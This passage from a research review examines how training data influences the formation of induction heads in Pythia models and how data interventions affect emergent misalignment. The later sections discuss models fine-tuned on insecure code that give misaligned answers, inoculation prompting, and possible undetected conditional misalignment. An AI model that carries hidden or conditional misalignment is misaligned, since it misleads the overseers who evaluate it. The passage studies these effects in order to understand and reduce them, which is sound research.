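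An influence score is an estimate, so they tested it by retraining the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 160 million weights. In the smallest, an induction head forms between steps 1,000 and 2,000, during which the model reads 1,024,000 passages. They ranked all of these passages and selected the top 100,000. In one run they deleted the selected passages by ignoring their gradients, and in another they inserted extra copies at step 900. Control runs deleted or repeated the same number of randomly chosen passages, so the total amount of text could not explain any difference. They did the same for previous-token heads, which attend to the word just before the current one.

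Deleting the selected passages delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or repeating random passages had almost no effect. The influential passages were often repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML or a meaningless string repeated many times, which makes sense because these heads continue repeated sequences.

The size of the effect is clearest in a follow-up experiment. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential passages and write programs that generate similar text. Inserting this synthetic text raised the induction score, which measures how much attention the head gives to the right earlier token, in all four models:

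| Pythia model | Synthetic passages added | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million weights | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million weights | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million weights | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million weights | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

These are increases of 10 to 16 per cent at the end of the period in which the heads form, but in the main experiment, models trained with deletions, with repetitions or with neither all eventually reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues describe the selected passages as necessary for the circuit, but the evidence shows that they affect how quickly it forms. The induction score still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the passages in the period. Comparing models at a single training step could therefore show a strong effect of repetitive text that would have disappeared with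 longer training.

The timing of the passages mattered little. When the researchers replaced the influential passages from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from either earlier or later in training, the head developed better than with random replacements. The head apparently forms once the model has trained on enough suitable text, not in response to a special batch, and repetitive text makes it form sooner.

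### From the circuit to the behaviour

In-context learning also worsened when deleting the selected passages held back the development of induction heads, and it improved when repeating the passages advanced their development. Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 500th token of a text and its first 50, since a model that uses context well should predict later tokens better. They call the result direct causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but accept that unmeasured confounders are possible.

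The experiment has the same limit as assigning a dose of bad advice, because the researchers controlled the data but not the heads. Repetitive text may teach a model to use context in several ways, only one of which involves these heads. Crosbie and Shutova, whom the researchers cite, provide better evidence that the heads help models learn from context. They disabled induction heads in trained models and found that the models became worse at learning from examples in a prompt.

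Choosing data for its influence on one head narrows the range of alternative explanations. Passages that influenced one induction head had influence scores roughly ten times lower for most heads of other kinds, and repeating them hardly changed the models' general loss or their recall of facts. But the same passages also affected the other induction heads, so the intervention acts on a whole mechanism rather than a single component. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads stopped behaving like induction heads while others seemed to take over. A researcher who tracked only one head could therefore mistake a shift of the mechanism to other heads for a weakening of it.

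Relabelling harmful data raises the same problem. Drake and Eberstadt used inoculation prompting, adding a statement to each training example that the insecure code was a legitimate security exercise. Misaligned answers fell from about 5 per cent to none out of 800 in each of three seeds, and the movement along the persona direction nearly disappeared. The new wording produced both changes, so the result does not show that one caused the other. The inoculated models also wrote insecure code less often (9.7 per cent of coherent code in the first seed, compared with 27.8 per cent without inoculation), so they had learned less of the narrow behaviour.

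Kaczér and colleagues chose data for its expected effect on misalignment, much as researchers use influence functions to choose data for its effect on a circuit. They selected harmless examples that misaligned models predict much worse than the original model does, excluding refusals, and added them to a dataset of bad medical advice at 5 per cent of its size. Misalignment in the 7B model fell from 19.8 per cent to 1.5 per cent with the selected examples and to 4.4 per cent with randomly chosen harmless ones. In the 32B model, selected examples beat random ones on only two of the four datasets. Bad answers on the training topic remained as common as before, so these models may have undetected conditional misalignment of the kind that Dubiński and colleagues found after mixing harmless chat with insecure code.

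Combining the two kinds of intervention would connect the data to the behaviour more directly. A researcher could train three series of models at several doses of insecure code, one normally, one with the persona direction ablated throughout training, and one with a random direction ablated instead. If the persona direction is necessary for the data to cause misalignment, the dose-response curve will be flat in the second series and the same in the third as in the first.

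The persona-orthogonal experiment provides part of this comparison at a dose of 100 per cent. With ordinary LoRA, the rate of misaligned answers across the three seeds averaged 5.1 per cent after training on insecure code and 0.1 per cent after secure code, a difference of 5.0 percentage points. With the persona direction ablated, the rate after insecure code was 1.2 per cent. If the rate after secure code was still 0.1 per cent with the same ablation, the effect of the data would have shrunk from 5.0 points to 1.1.
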